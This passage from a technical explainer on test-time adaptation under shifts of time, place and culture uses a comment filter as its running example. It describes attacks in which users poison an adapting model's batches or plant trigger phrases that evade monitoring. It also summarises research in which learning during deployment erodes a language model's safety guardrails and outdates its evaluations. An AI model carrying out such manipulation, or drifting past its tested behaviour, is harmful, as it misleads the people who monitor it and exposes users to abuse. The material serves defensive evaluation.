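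Of the procedures discussed here, training on worked examples can help most under concept shift. Suppose people in the second country label ten comments and mark one containing the old insult as acceptable. That label is direct evidence of the new rule. If the company picks the ten comments at random, though, they may not include the insult. In the earlier example, 19% of comments contained it, so the chance that none of the ten would is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. The company should instead include several comments with each word it has doubts about. The result would also depend on who labeled the comments.

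### Training on the model's own majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the rewarded ones. The reward usually depends on a known right answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question 64 times and replaces the known answer with the most common answer. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.

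On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this method raised one model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across the six models in the main comparison, the gains on AIME ranged from 5.4 to 27.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. The models trained on the AIME questions 80 times before being tested on them, so this was closer to prolonged training on one exam than to adapting to a stream of comments.

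A model can learn from its own votes even when they are often wrong, because most of the rewards can still be correct. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that wrong answers to mathematics problems tend to differ from one another. Suppose that, out of 64 answers, 10 agree on a wrong number, 4 are right, and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. The program wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly withholds a reward from the 4, but it correctly gives the other 50 nothing, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

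A filter with two labels has no such protection. If the majority answer is "abusive" and the right label is "acceptable", every reward is wrong, because "abusive" answers are rewarded and "acceptable" ones are not. The limited choice of answers in GPQA may partly explain why gains there were so much smaller, though a lack of scientific knowledge could also be the cause.

Suppose the filter is a language model that answers "abusive" 60% of the time for a comment with the old insult. In 64 answers, "abusive" would be the majority answer about 93% of the time, and training would then push the 60% higher. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which training rewards a common wrong answer and makes it more common. It proposes checking answers with an external tool, which makes sense for calculations, but a calculator can't determine whether people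 in the second country find a comment abusive.

More votes wouldn't help either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into two parts. One comes from taking a limited number of answers, and the paper's method reduces its effects. The other is a bias in the majority the model would reach with unlimited answers. According to the paper, this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. In the example, 6,400 answers would make the vote for "abusive" almost certain, whatever people in the second country thought.

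Models trained this way can do better than their original majority vote. In one experiment, average accuracy rose to more than 20 points above that of the initial vote, because the votes improved during training. This requires that better reasoning tends to lead to the right answer. Zuo and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder problems, with 16.8 points on the hardest of five categories in a mathematics test compared with 45.4 on the easiest, and attribute this to a lack of prior knowledge. Similarly, a model that has learned only the old meaning of an insult won't discover the new one through more reasoning.

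### Differences in judgement remain untested

Hardt and Sun, Akyürek and colleagues, and Zuo and colleagues did not test their methods on groups of people who would label the same input differently. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' image study, in which instructions and sample ratings in the prompt moved model judges towards one country's ratings without changing their weights. Training on such samples might close more of the gap, as training on examples did for the reasoning tasks, but it might also make the judge overconfident about a handful of opinions.

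The company could find out with a few hundred comments labelled in the second country. It would set most of them aside for testing and use the rest in three versions of the filter: one with written instructions about local usage, one with labelled examples in the prompt, and one that also trains on those examples. If the second version does as well as the third, the company doesn't need to change the weights.

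## What adaptation recovers on real gaps of time, place and culture

Most of the large gains from adaptation were measured on artificially corrupted images. A program that adds fog changes every picture in much the same way and leaves every label correct. When a comment filter moves to another country, the changes are less uniform and some labels may no longer be correct. Tests on photographs, patient records and comments from other places and years better indicate what the company could expect.

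A gain in points means little unless we know how many points there were to regain. A more useful figure is the share of the recoverable loss:

share regained = (adapted − source) / (target oracle − source)

All three terms are accuracies on target data. For example, the filter trained on 2021 comments scored 76% on 2024 comments, while one trained on 2024 labels scored 83%. If adaptation raised the 76% to 78%, it would regain two of the seven lost points, or 29%. Kalluri and colleagues call this measure *relative accuracy gain*. At 100%, the adapted model is as accurate as the target oracle, and a negative share means adaptation lowered accuracy.

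### Household objects on other continents

Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, trained a network on 2,930 labelled DollarStreet photographs from North America and Europe. They then adapted it to 8,813 photographs from Asia, Africa and South America without using the labels for those photographs. Their accuracy figures weight the 58 types of object equally.

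The source model scored 54.66% on the other continents and the target oracle scored 67.73%. Of four adaptation methods, the best was a simple form of self-training, which trains on pseudo-labels when the model is at least 90% confident. It scored 58.71%, so the share it regained was

(58.71 − 54.66) / (67.73 − 54.66) = 4.05 / 13.07 = 31%

The other three methods regained between 1% and 8%.

A second test used photographs from the web, with about 24,000 from North America as the source and 59,000 from Asia, Australia and South America as the target. The source model scored 42.88%, the same self-training method 45.22% and the oracle 56.78%, so self-training recovered 17% of the gap between the source model and the oracle. Two of the other methods did slightly worse than no adaptation.

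These methods had advantages that test-time training lacks. They went through the whole target set 100 times in the first test and 40 times in the second, and kept training on the labelled source images. A filter that adapts to a stream receives each comment once and has to classify it before later ones arrive. Picking the best of the four methods also requires target labels.

But the oracle's advantage came partly from having more data. In the first test, it trained on about 7,000 labelled photographs, while the source model trained on about 2,600. If an oracle with as few labels as the source model had scored 64%, the share regained would have been 43%. An oracle's score measures how well a model can do with the available target labels, which isn't quite the same as measuring the loss caused by the shift.

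### Larger datasets, smaller shares

More data didn't raise the share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovered in GeoNet. Kalluri and colleagues tried eight methods on photographs from the United States and Asia, adapting a network from each region to the other for both scenes and objects. In all 32 tests, the adapted network was less accurate than the unadapted one. The worst method lowered accuracy on objects in the Asian photographs from 37.0% to 25.6%. The researchers used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning them for GeoNet, so better settings might have helped.

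Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, ran similar tests on eight datasets from practical uses of machine learning. Adaptation clearly helped on only two. In one, models identified land use from satellite images. They trained on images from before 2013 and were tested on images from later years, and the score was their accuracy in the region where they did worst. Noisy Student scored best on this dataset. In this method, a fully trained teacher model labels the new images, a student model trains on those labels, and the process repeats.

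For four of the eight datasets, Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model on the unlabelled data with its true labels. This model can serve as an oracle. The table shows the best adaptation method in each test, with scores in per cent.

| Test | Researchers | Source model | Best adapted | Oracle | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects, other continents | Prabhu and colleagues | 54.7 | 58.7 | 67.7 | 31% |
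| Web photographs, other continents | Prabhu and colleagues | 42.9 | 45.2 | 56.8 | 17% |
| Satellite images, later years | Sagawa and colleagues | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 | 13% |
| Online comments, worst group | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 11% |
| Objects, US to Asia | Kalluri and colleagues | 37.0 | 36.7 | 60.4 | −1% |
| Objects, Asia to US | Kalluri and colleagues | 40.4 | 40.3 | 56.4 | −1% |
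| Wildlife, new camera sites | Sagawa and colleagues | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 | −1% |
| Scenes, Asia to US | Kalluri and colleagues | 21.0 | 17.8 | 56.4 | −9% |
| Scenes, US to Asia | Kalluri and colleagues | 36.3 | 34.7 | 49.6 | −12% |
| Product reviews, worst-served users | Sagawa and colleagues | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 | −14% |

The shares for comments and reviews are imprecise because even the true labels added only two or three points. For comments, the gain of 0.3 points is also much smaller than the variation between training runs. The wildlife test was harder for the methods because their unlabelled photographs came from camera sites other than those in the test.

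The same methods can do much better on less realistic shifts. When Sagawa and colleagues adapted a network from photographs to sketches, FixMatch, which updates its pseudo-labels with every batch, raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%. On the satellite images, it lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 32.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose the settings for sketches using labelled sketches, as is common in such research, while for the satellite images they used labels from a separate validation set.

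They suggest that constantly updating pseudo-labels may hurt, since Noisy Student, which updates them much more slowly, did better. If so, methods that adapt to a stream would be at a disadvantage, because they have to start updating before much of the target data has arrived.

### Comments and reviews

The comment dataset is the closest of these to the filter. It contains 448,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the score is the lowest accuracy among groups of comments that mention a particular demographic identity. Sagawa and colleagues further trained a small language model to fill in hidden words in another 1.55 million unlabelled comments, then trained it to classify the labelled ones. Accuracy for the worst group was 65.7%, compared with 66.6% without the extra training.

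Filling in hidden words seemed the task most likely to teach the filter new slang. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it may have failed here because the model's original training text already resembled online comments, so there was little new language to learn. The dataset also wasn't designed to test a move to another year or country. The filter could gain more from comments with unfamiliar slang, but this test doesn't show that it would.

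Their results on reviews were similar. A model had to predict the star ratings that new reviewers gave, and the score was its accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Training on 268,761 unlabelled reviews from the target didn't help. Adding the true ratings of the same reviews raised the score by only 2.2 points, so unfamiliar language was probably not the main difficulty.

### Changes over time

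The tests so far gave models all their unlabelled data in advance. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) tested methods that adapt as the data arrive, using three collections of dated images. Networks trained on yearbook portraits up to 1969 classified portraits from 1970 to 2013. Networks trained on pictures of electronic products and vehicles from 2009 to 2011 classified later pictures, up to 2020. Networks trained on satellite images up to 2012 classified images from 2013 to 2017.

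Schirmer and colleagues also propose STAD, which changes only the network's final layer. That layer holds a list of numbers for each class, which can serve as the centre of a cluster of features. As fashions change, the features of new portraits move, and STAD moves each centre with them. It assumes that each centre stays close to where it was in the previous period. Without that assumption, its accuracy on the portraits fell from 85.5% to 61.0%.

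The table gives accuracy in per cent when the classes in each batch were roughly balanced. T3A is an older method that also adapts only the final layer. The last column is for CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing corruption.

| Method | Portraits | Products and vehicles | Satellite images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 | 73.46 |
| Batch statistics only | 84.54 | 45.72 | 67.60 | 85.41 |
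| Tent | 84.53 | 45.73 | 67.86 | 87.57 |
| CoTTA | 84.35 | 46.13 | 68.50 | 88.23 |
| T3A | 83.49 | 57.63 | 66.77 | 74.94 |
| STAD | 85.50 | 56.67 | 68.87 | 76.99 |

Tent gained 14 points on corrupted images but only three on portraits, and it lost 11 on products and vehicles. No method improved on the unadapted network for satellite images. A developer who chose CoTTA for its high score on corrupted images would have made the product classifier much worse. Schirmer and colleagues tuned the older methods extensively and reported the best results, so a company without labels to tune with might do worse than the table suggests.

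The results on the portraits are the most promising. A more computationally demanding version of STAD reached 86.22% accuracy, and in some years of the 1980s STAD was about ten points better than the unadapted network. But the unadapted network's accuracy varied between training runs by about four points, nearly as much as the average gain. There was also no target oracle, so we can't calculate how much of the lost accuracy STAD regained. The more demanding version would have regained 36% of the loss if an oracle had scored 95%, or 57% if the oracle had scored 90%.

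The difference may come from how the two Wild-Time datasets change. According to Iovine and colleagues, changes in the portraits are smooth and mostly affect the inputs, while changes in the satellite images combine differences of time and place. The portraits are therefore closer to the gradual covariate shift that these methods assume. Yao and colleagues, who assembled both datasets, found that most existing approaches could not effectively reduce the drop in performance caused by natural change over time. They point out that a feature may be reliable only for a certain period, so a method must also detect when to stop using it.

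Schirmer and colleagues report much larger gains when images arrive one class at a time. STAD then reached 86.25% on the satellite images, 17 points more than the unadapted network, while Tent fell to 10.21%. The gain probably comes mostly from the order of the images rather than from adapting to change over time. If the last 50 images all showed airports, the next one probably does too, and a method can use that pattern even if nothing else has changed. In the same study, a method called LAME gained 17 points on a newly collected set of ImageNet pictures when they arrived in class order, and nothing when they were mixed. Comments in a heated thread may share a label for a while, but are unlikely to do so for thousands in a row.

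*BayesTTA* (2025) applies this kind of test to vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text. Two of its four datasets are the portraits and satellite images, and the other two contain synthetic changes. The paper weights each period's accuracy by its number of images, so a good average could hide a poor result in a period with few images.

### Patients in other hospitals

*Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* evaluates test-time training on records from real institutions, which few papers do. The model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. Its training data covers 24,943 stays at one site between 2016 and 2023, 5.2% of which led to ventilation.

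The self-supervised task is to fill in hidden entries in a patient's record, such as breathing rate or blood test results. The study's own version, AdaTTT, more often hides the entries that matter most for predicting ventilation, and it keeps the features close to four typical patterns from the training data. For each new input, the program takes five gradient steps and then resets the encoder.

The AUC in the table is the probability, in per cent, that the model ranks a patient who needed ventilation above one who didn't. The researchers drew a sample from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records.

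| Test records | Stays | Led to ventilation | No adaptation | Standard test-time training | AdaTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same site, first half of 2024 | 1,835 | 104 | 84.01 | 82.55 | 85.02 |
| Second site, 2023–2024 | 2,564 | 141 | 83.75 | 82.81 | 84.10 |
| MIMIC-IV | 2,069 | 244 | 75.28 | 76.45 | 77.17 |

Standard test-time training made predictions worse at the two sites where the original model still worked well, and improved them on MIMIC-IV, where the original model did not. AdaTTT improved them on all three, by between 0.35 and 1.89 points. There is no target oracle here either, so the recoverable loss can only be estimated. If patients in MIMIC-IV were as predictable as those at the first site, that loss would be 8.73 points, and AdaTTT would have recovered about 22% of it.

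Even these gains are uncertain. The study's margins of error cover variation between repeated runs on the same patients, but not the variation from sampling different patients. With 104 ventilated cases, that sampling gives an AUC of 84% a margin of about five points. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a one-point gain could still be due to chance.

The researchers also tried keeping the updates from one patient to the next, which had worked much better than resetting for Sun and colleagues' corrupted images. At the second site and on MIMIC-IV, performance rose at first, then gradually declined as more patients arrived. The researchers attribute the decline to accumulated noise. Updates from one patient's record may also be of little use for the next patient's, whereas the corrupted images in a stream all had the same fault.

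The AdaTTT paper warns that the method may be sensitive to extreme changes in P(Y|X), such as different clinical practices. Its label records whether doctors ventilated a patient, which depends on their practice as well as on how ill the patient was. If one hospital ventilates earlier than another, the same record should lead to a different prediction, and the model can't learn the hospital's policy by filling in missing blood tests.

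### New scanners and stains

Adaptation did best where equipment changed but the labels kept their meaning. In the other clear success reported by Sagawa and colleagues, the task was to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The training slides came from three hospitals and the test slides from another hospital, where different staining could change the colours.

Accuracy at the new hospital was 82.0% without adaptation and 91.4% with SwAV, which first trained the network on the new hospital's unlabelled slides to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image. The researchers then trained the network on the labelled slides. They had no target oracle (a model trained on labelled slides from the new hospital) for comparison, but the adapted model scored 92.3% at the original hospitals, so adaptation must have recovered most of the loss.

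Conditions for adaptation were unusually good because a different stain does not change whether tissue is tumour, and 600,030 unlabelled patches were available from the new hospital. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues' MRI method, which recovered most of the lost performance, had a similar advantage because the scanner's measurements limited which images could be correct.

Much of the improvement also required no slides from the new hospital. A network trained without altered images scored 70.8% there. Randomly changing the training images, including their colours, raised this to 82.0%, and SwAV added the remaining 9.4 points. SwAV took about three days on four graphics cards, which is too slow to adapt the model between one slide and the next. Four other methods made the model less accurate, the worst of them lowering accuracy to 67.7%, and fewer methods raised accuracy than lowered it.

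### Why most of the loss remains

A changed labelling rule probably isn't the main reason for the poor results on object photographs. Prabhu and colleagues removed subjective categories such as "most loved items", and most of the remaining objects would get the same label on different continents. Adaptation therefore failed to reverse most of the drop in performance even where the new images should have contained useful information.

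A new labelling rule would add to this shortfall for the comment filter. In the earlier example, the new rule accounted for seven of the 12 points lost. If adaptation regained 31% of the other five, the same share as for household objects, the filter would recover about 1.6 of the 12.

There is better evidence that changes in surroundings and in the varieties of object are responsible. Most of the toothbrushes in Prabhu and colleagues' source photographs were in bathrooms, while those in the target were in many other places. Brooms made up a larger share of cleaning equipment in the target than in the source. Heat maps of the adapted model's mistakes showed that the model often relied on the background. The model also fell further behind the oracle on classes where the mix of varieties had changed more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.39 in the two tests. These correlations explain less than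 a fifth of the variation between classes, so other causes must matter too.

Shifting all the features in the same direction can correct for fog, but not for differences such as toothbrushes on roofs or brooms in place of vacuum cleaners. Making source and target features look alike overall could even match the wrong classes with each other.

Small samples explain little of the shortfall in these tests. Results were worse on GeoNet, which provided about 69,000 to 187,000 training images for each target, than on DollarStreet, which provided 8,813. Sample size matters more when a model adapts while making predictions. Schirmer and colleagues found that methods relying on batch statistics dropped to almost random guessing on satellite images when batches were very small.

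Weak starting models are a more plausible cause. A network with about 37% accuracy, as in GeoNet, gives nearly two thirds of the images wrong pseudo-labels unless it filters them. In Prabhu and colleagues' two tests, adaptation recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy when the source model was more accurate, but two tests can't establish a pattern.

The networks were also modest by current standards. The GeoNet methods all adapted a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the text tests used a small language model. As noted earlier, though, even much larger image models didn't close the GeoNet gap. The experiments don't show whether a 2026 model would benefit more from adaptation because it produces better pseudo-labels, or less because its original training already covered most of what adaptation could add.

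### Differences of culture

None of these tests varied whose labels counted as correct. The photographs came from different cultures, but each had one fixed label. Prabhu and colleagues say they did not consider *semantic drift*, as when people in one country call something a chair that people in another would call a sofa. The labels for their web photographs came from matching users' tags to a list of categories. The researchers then dropped categories with many apparently wrong labels, which may also have removed some real differences in usage.

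A benchmark with one label per item can make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose the company tests its filter on 1,000 comments from the second country. Its original annotators and the people there agree about 800 of them and disagree about the other 200. Since there are only two labels, a filter that disagrees with one group about a disputed comment must agree with the other. The invented results are:

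| Filter | Right on the 800 agreed comments | Follows the original annotators on the 200 disputed ones | Accuracy by their labels | Accuracy by local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 640 | 140 | 78% | 70% |
| After adaptation | 660 | 190 | 85% | 67% |

Accuracy rises by seven points when measured against the original annotators' labels, but falls by three points for people in the second country, because the filter now applies the old rule more consistently.

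The share regained would have the same fault if the original annotators also labelled the oracle's training data. If the oracle scored 90% by their labels, the share would be 58%, even though the filter had become worse for its users. Both the oracle's training labels and the test labels have to come from those users.

A proper test would have both populations label the same items, adapt a model to unlabelled material from the target, and score the model separately against each set of labels. Lee and colleagues' image study has the right form, but it used few annotators, and many of its images were chosen to divide them. A random sample of comments, labelled by larger groups in both countries, would show how often adaptation moves the filter towards the wrong group's labels.

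## Attacks on adapting models, and how to evaluate a model that changes in use

In the tests described so far, nobody chose the unlabelled inputs to mislead the model. The operators of a comment filter can't assume this, because some of the people whose comments it hides want it to fail. These people can disguise their own comments from a fixed filter, but they can't change how it treats anyone else's. If the filter adapts to the comments it receives, everyone who posts a comment also supplies training data.

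### How one user's input changes another's result

The earlier example of batch normalisation shows how this can happen. The filter hid comments whose hostility score was above the batch mean of 4, which was midway between the typical scores of acceptable comments (2) and abusive ones (6). Suppose 99 comments in a batch of 100 have a mean score of 4, and an attacker writes the remaining one to score 204. The batch mean rises to 6, and about half of the abusive comments get through.

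A real filter may never produce such an extreme score, but a large enough group of attackers wouldn't need one. If they posted enough abuse at once to make up 90% of a batch, the mean would be 5.6 and about a third of the abuse would get through.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this kind of influence in image classifiers that adapted to corrupted pictures in batches of 200. They tried to make the model give one unaltered picture in each batch a particular wrong label by changing only other pictures in the batch. On ImageNet, ten malicious pictures were enough in at least 92.8% of trials with each of six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10, ten succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials, but 40 succeeded in at least 82.9%. An attacker could also try to raise the overall error rate. With Tent, 20 malicious pictures raised the error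 rate on the other ImageNet pictures from 45% to 75%.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other pictures in the batch. A malicious employee might have that access, but an ordinary user wouldn't.

### Attackers with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the original model, which may be public, but not its parameters after adaptation. The attacker can't see other users' inputs and supplies only part of the stream. The table compares the error on other users' pictures, in per cent, without an attack and under the most damaging of the attacks that spread malicious inputs evenly through the stream.

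| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | not tested | not tested |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |

Most of these errors were higher when the attacker instead concentrated the malicious inputs in a short period. CoTTA's error then reached 20.9% on CIFAR-10 and 72.4% on ImageNet.

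Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. On ImageNet, all three methods still made fewer errors under attack than the unadapted model. But these images were so badly corrupted that adaptation could greatly reduce errors. When data shifts because of real changes in time and place, adaptation often improves accuracy by only a few points, so even losses as small as CoTTA's on CIFAR-10 could cancel much of the benefit. CoTTA also handled these attacks far better than the long, harmless streams in *RDumb*, so a company has to test both attacks and long periods of normal use.

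Some attacks are hard to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes one that affects only inputs carrying a marker the attacker chose. It succeeded about 90% of the time, while the overall pattern of the model's predictions stayed close to normal. A comment filter attacked this way might let through abuse that contained a certain harmless phrase and still hide the usual share of comments, so an alarm that monitors only that share would miss the attack.

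All these experiments used images, which an attacker can alter by amounts too small for people to see. Text can only be changed by whole characters, so the success rates may not carry over to comments. But a text filter that learns from its inputs has the same vulnerability, because strangers can influence its updates.

### What the defences achieve

Many adaptation methods ignore inputs on which the model is uncertain. This helps less against an attacker than against ordinary noise, because the model can be confident about malicious inputs. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, made 20% of each batch malicious and applied two such filters. At least 15% of the remaining inputs were malicious.

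Su and colleagues found the same weakness when they added defences to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10. They used one attack that makes the model uncertain and one that makes it confidently wrong. Ignoring uncertain inputs cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9% under the first attack, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the second. Also requiring the model to give consistent answers to altered copies of each picture cut the errors to 20.1% and 24.0%. Then adding a slowly changing teacher brought both to about 20%, roughly the error without an attack. These results are encouraging, although an attacker who knew about the defences might get round them.

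Park and colleagues replace the batch mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious input can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the genuine values if fewer than half the inputs are malicious. In the example above, the comment that scored 204 would hardly move the median.

The guarantee is limited because that range can be wide. If a fifth of the batch were malicious comments with very high scores, the median would rise from 4 to 5.3, and a quarter of the genuine abusive comments would get through. The median also doesn't solve the problem of class proportions. If only 10% of comments were abusive and nobody attacked, the median would be about 2.1 and the filter would hide 44% of the acceptable comments, compared with about a third with the mean. In Park and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, switching to the median reduced accuracy only slightly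 when there was no attack.

In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) make several altered copies of each picture, for example by blurring it. The program compares the model's features for the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and adapts the model to a weighted average of the remaining predictions. Blurring weakens a malicious pattern, so an attacked original should agree least with the copies and be discarded. This made several adaptation methods more resistant to attack and kept their accuracy on ordinary pictures competitive. The nearest equivalent for comments would be paraphrasing, which is riskier because a paraphrase can add or remove an insult.

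### Resetting and keeping updates

How far an attack can spread depends on what the model keeps between inputs. Standard test-time training resets the encoder after each input, so a malicious comment can affect only the decision about that comment. Wu and colleagues excluded such single-input methods from their study for this reason, and noted that these methods usually perform worse than those that use a batch.

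Resetting after each batch protects later users but not those whose comments are in the same batch. It would have done little against Wu and colleagues' main attacks, which worked through the statistics of the current batch. If the filter keeps its updates, a malicious comment can also affect people who post hours later, and small effects can add up. Resetting every 1,000 batches, as RDumb does, ends the accumulated damage but doesn't prevent it.

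The company could also limit how many comments from one account enter each update batch, or leave out accounts created that week. An attacker would then need more accounts and more time, but the filter would adapt more slowly to new users, who may be the ones using the new slang.

### When the tested model no longer exists

Even without an attacker, an adapting model moves away from the version its developers tested. This can affect safety as well as accuracy. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that test-time training can weaken the safety behaviour of language models.

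The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the general problem. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, so the evaluation results apply until the next version. If the model learns while people use it, those results describe an earlier version of the model.

The article's main example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When the assistant refuses a request, some users object, most of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that objections usually come from honest people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The original test of its refusals is now out of date, even though nobody has attacked it. If the assistant then causes harm, investigators may struggle to tell whether the original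 training or the later learning was responsible. According to the article, the leading language models did not yet learn this way at scale.

One reply is that an evaluator can test the update rule, its limits and its monitoring as well as the weights. This works well for a filter that resets after every comment, because its starting weights and update rule never change. Apart from random choices, such as which words to hide, the filter always treats the same comment the same way, so an evaluator can test the whole procedure on a sample of comments, as with a fixed filter.

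The reply is less convincing if the filter keeps its updates, because each decision then depends on all the earlier comments and their order. The evaluator has to test the filter on many streams long enough to reveal a slow collapse like Tent's, and some of the streams have to be malicious. Regular resets help here too, because if the filter resets every 1,000 batches, the evaluator never needs a longer stream than that. But no set of tests can include every stream an attacker might design, so the company also has to keep checking the filter in use.

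### What an evaluator should ask for

For a filter that keeps its updates, the evaluator should ask the company for five things:

- A log of every update, the comments and accounts behind it, and the version of the filter that made each decision. Otherwise nobody can work out when a problem began or which hidden comments to review.
- A limit on change, with adaptation pausing when the filter reaches it. A limit on predictions is more useful than one on parameters, since a small change in parameters can alter many predictions. The company might pause if the adapted and original filters disagree on more than 5% of a fixed set of comments.
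- A frozen copy of the original filter, which classifies the same comments in the background.
- Saved earlier versions, and a rehearsed way to restore them. Restoring one discards everything the filter has learned since, good or bad, and doesn't undo the decisions it has already made.
- Repeated tests on newly labelled comments, both on a schedule and after any alarm.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes update logs, limits on change and continuing certification, but it warns that a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. The company can avoid this by testing a separate copy of the filter and deleting the copy afterwards. The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. That may be difficult, because even a small adjustable part can affect every prediction. Tent, for example, changes only the normalisation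 layers and can still collapse.

With the frozen copy, the company needs far fewer labels to find out whether adaptation is helping. Suppose the two filters disagree on 300 of 10,000 comments. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 300 disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. The company has people in the second country label those 300, and the adapted filter is right on 180 and the frozen one on 120. Adaptation has gained 60 correct decisions in 10,000, or 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. A random sample of 300 comments would contain about nine disagreements, far too few to measure such a small gain.

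Looking at the disagreements might also expose the kind of attack Nguyen and Nguyen describe, if many of the disputed comments contained the same odd phrase. It wouldn't reveal comments that both filters get wrong, such as friendly uses of the old insult, so the company still needs a random labelled sample to find those.

### Rules for systems that learn in use

The European Union's AI Act covers both the fit of the data and learning after release for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10(4) requires datasets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A developer who trained a high-risk system in one country and sold it in another would have to consider whether the data suited the second country. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires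 developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels seems to carry this risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary comment moderation, so these two articles probably wouldn't cover the filter. They could cover a model that predicts which patients will need a ventilator, if it counts as a medical device.

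The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA therefore evaluates a procedure for changing the device as well as the device itself.

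Such a plan suits occasional updates better than continuous ones. Niu and colleagues distinguish models that improve while in use from pipelines that save deployment data for later training. A hospital supplier that saved deployment data could train a new version every few months and test it on labelled records before release. If the model changed after every patient, the supplier couldn't run that test before each change, so it would have to show in advance that the limits on the model's updates were strict enough.

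## Choosing between adaptation, new labels and retraining

Continuous updating is one of several remedies, and the right one depends on what has changed. The company should start with a random sample of comments from the second country, labelled by people there. If the filter's loss on that sample is too small to matter, the company can leave the filter frozen and repeat the check every few months. Otherwise, it can estimate how much of the loss comes from each type of shift and address the largest first.

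| Finding | Remedies that can work | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Leave the model frozen | A random labelled sample at regular intervals | A good average hides a large loss in a small group |
| Covariate shift, with inputs that were rare in training | Reweight the old data and retrain | Old labelled data and new unlabelled data | A few old labels gain too much influence |
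| Covariate shift, with inputs absent from training | Test-time adaptation, or labels for the unfamiliar inputs | A stream of new inputs, and some labels to check the result | Collapse, manipulation by users, or no gain |
| Label shift | Correct the class proportions | The model's error rates for each class, and new unlabelled data | The estimate is wrong if inputs within each class have also changed |
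| Concept shift | Fine-tune on a small set of local labels | Labels from the people whose judgement counts | The labels come from the wrong people |
| Shift that continues | Retrain on a schedule or after a trigger | A regular supply of new labels | The trigger misses a change in the labelling rule |
| Disagreement within the target population | Model groups of annotators separately | Individual votes, with information about the voters | The choice of whose votes count is arbitrary |
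| Unknown cause, or no suitable labels | Restrict the model's use and send difficult cases to people | A way to recognise the difficult cases | Cost and delay |

Adaptation methods also have to suit the type of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that no approach was best everywhere. Updating normalisation layers worked well on corrupted images but was less competitive on natural shifts. Under label shift, existing methods stayed fairly stable but didn't make use of the changed class proportions.

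Methods that use no new labels can address at most five of the 12 lost points in the earlier breakdown, three from changed inputs and two from changed class proportions. Labels from the second country can help with all 12, because they cover the new words, the new share of abuse and the new labelling rule. The company should therefore usually buy local labels first and then test whether adaptation adds anything. Adaptation makes more sense when the labelling rule is stable and labels are very expensive or can't be collected fast enough to keep up with changing inputs.

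### Reweighting the old comments

Under covariate shift, the company can reuse its 2021 labels by giving more weight to comments that resemble the new ones. It can estimate the weights with a domain classifier. If the classifier gives a comment a probability d of being new, the comment's weight is

d / (1 − d)

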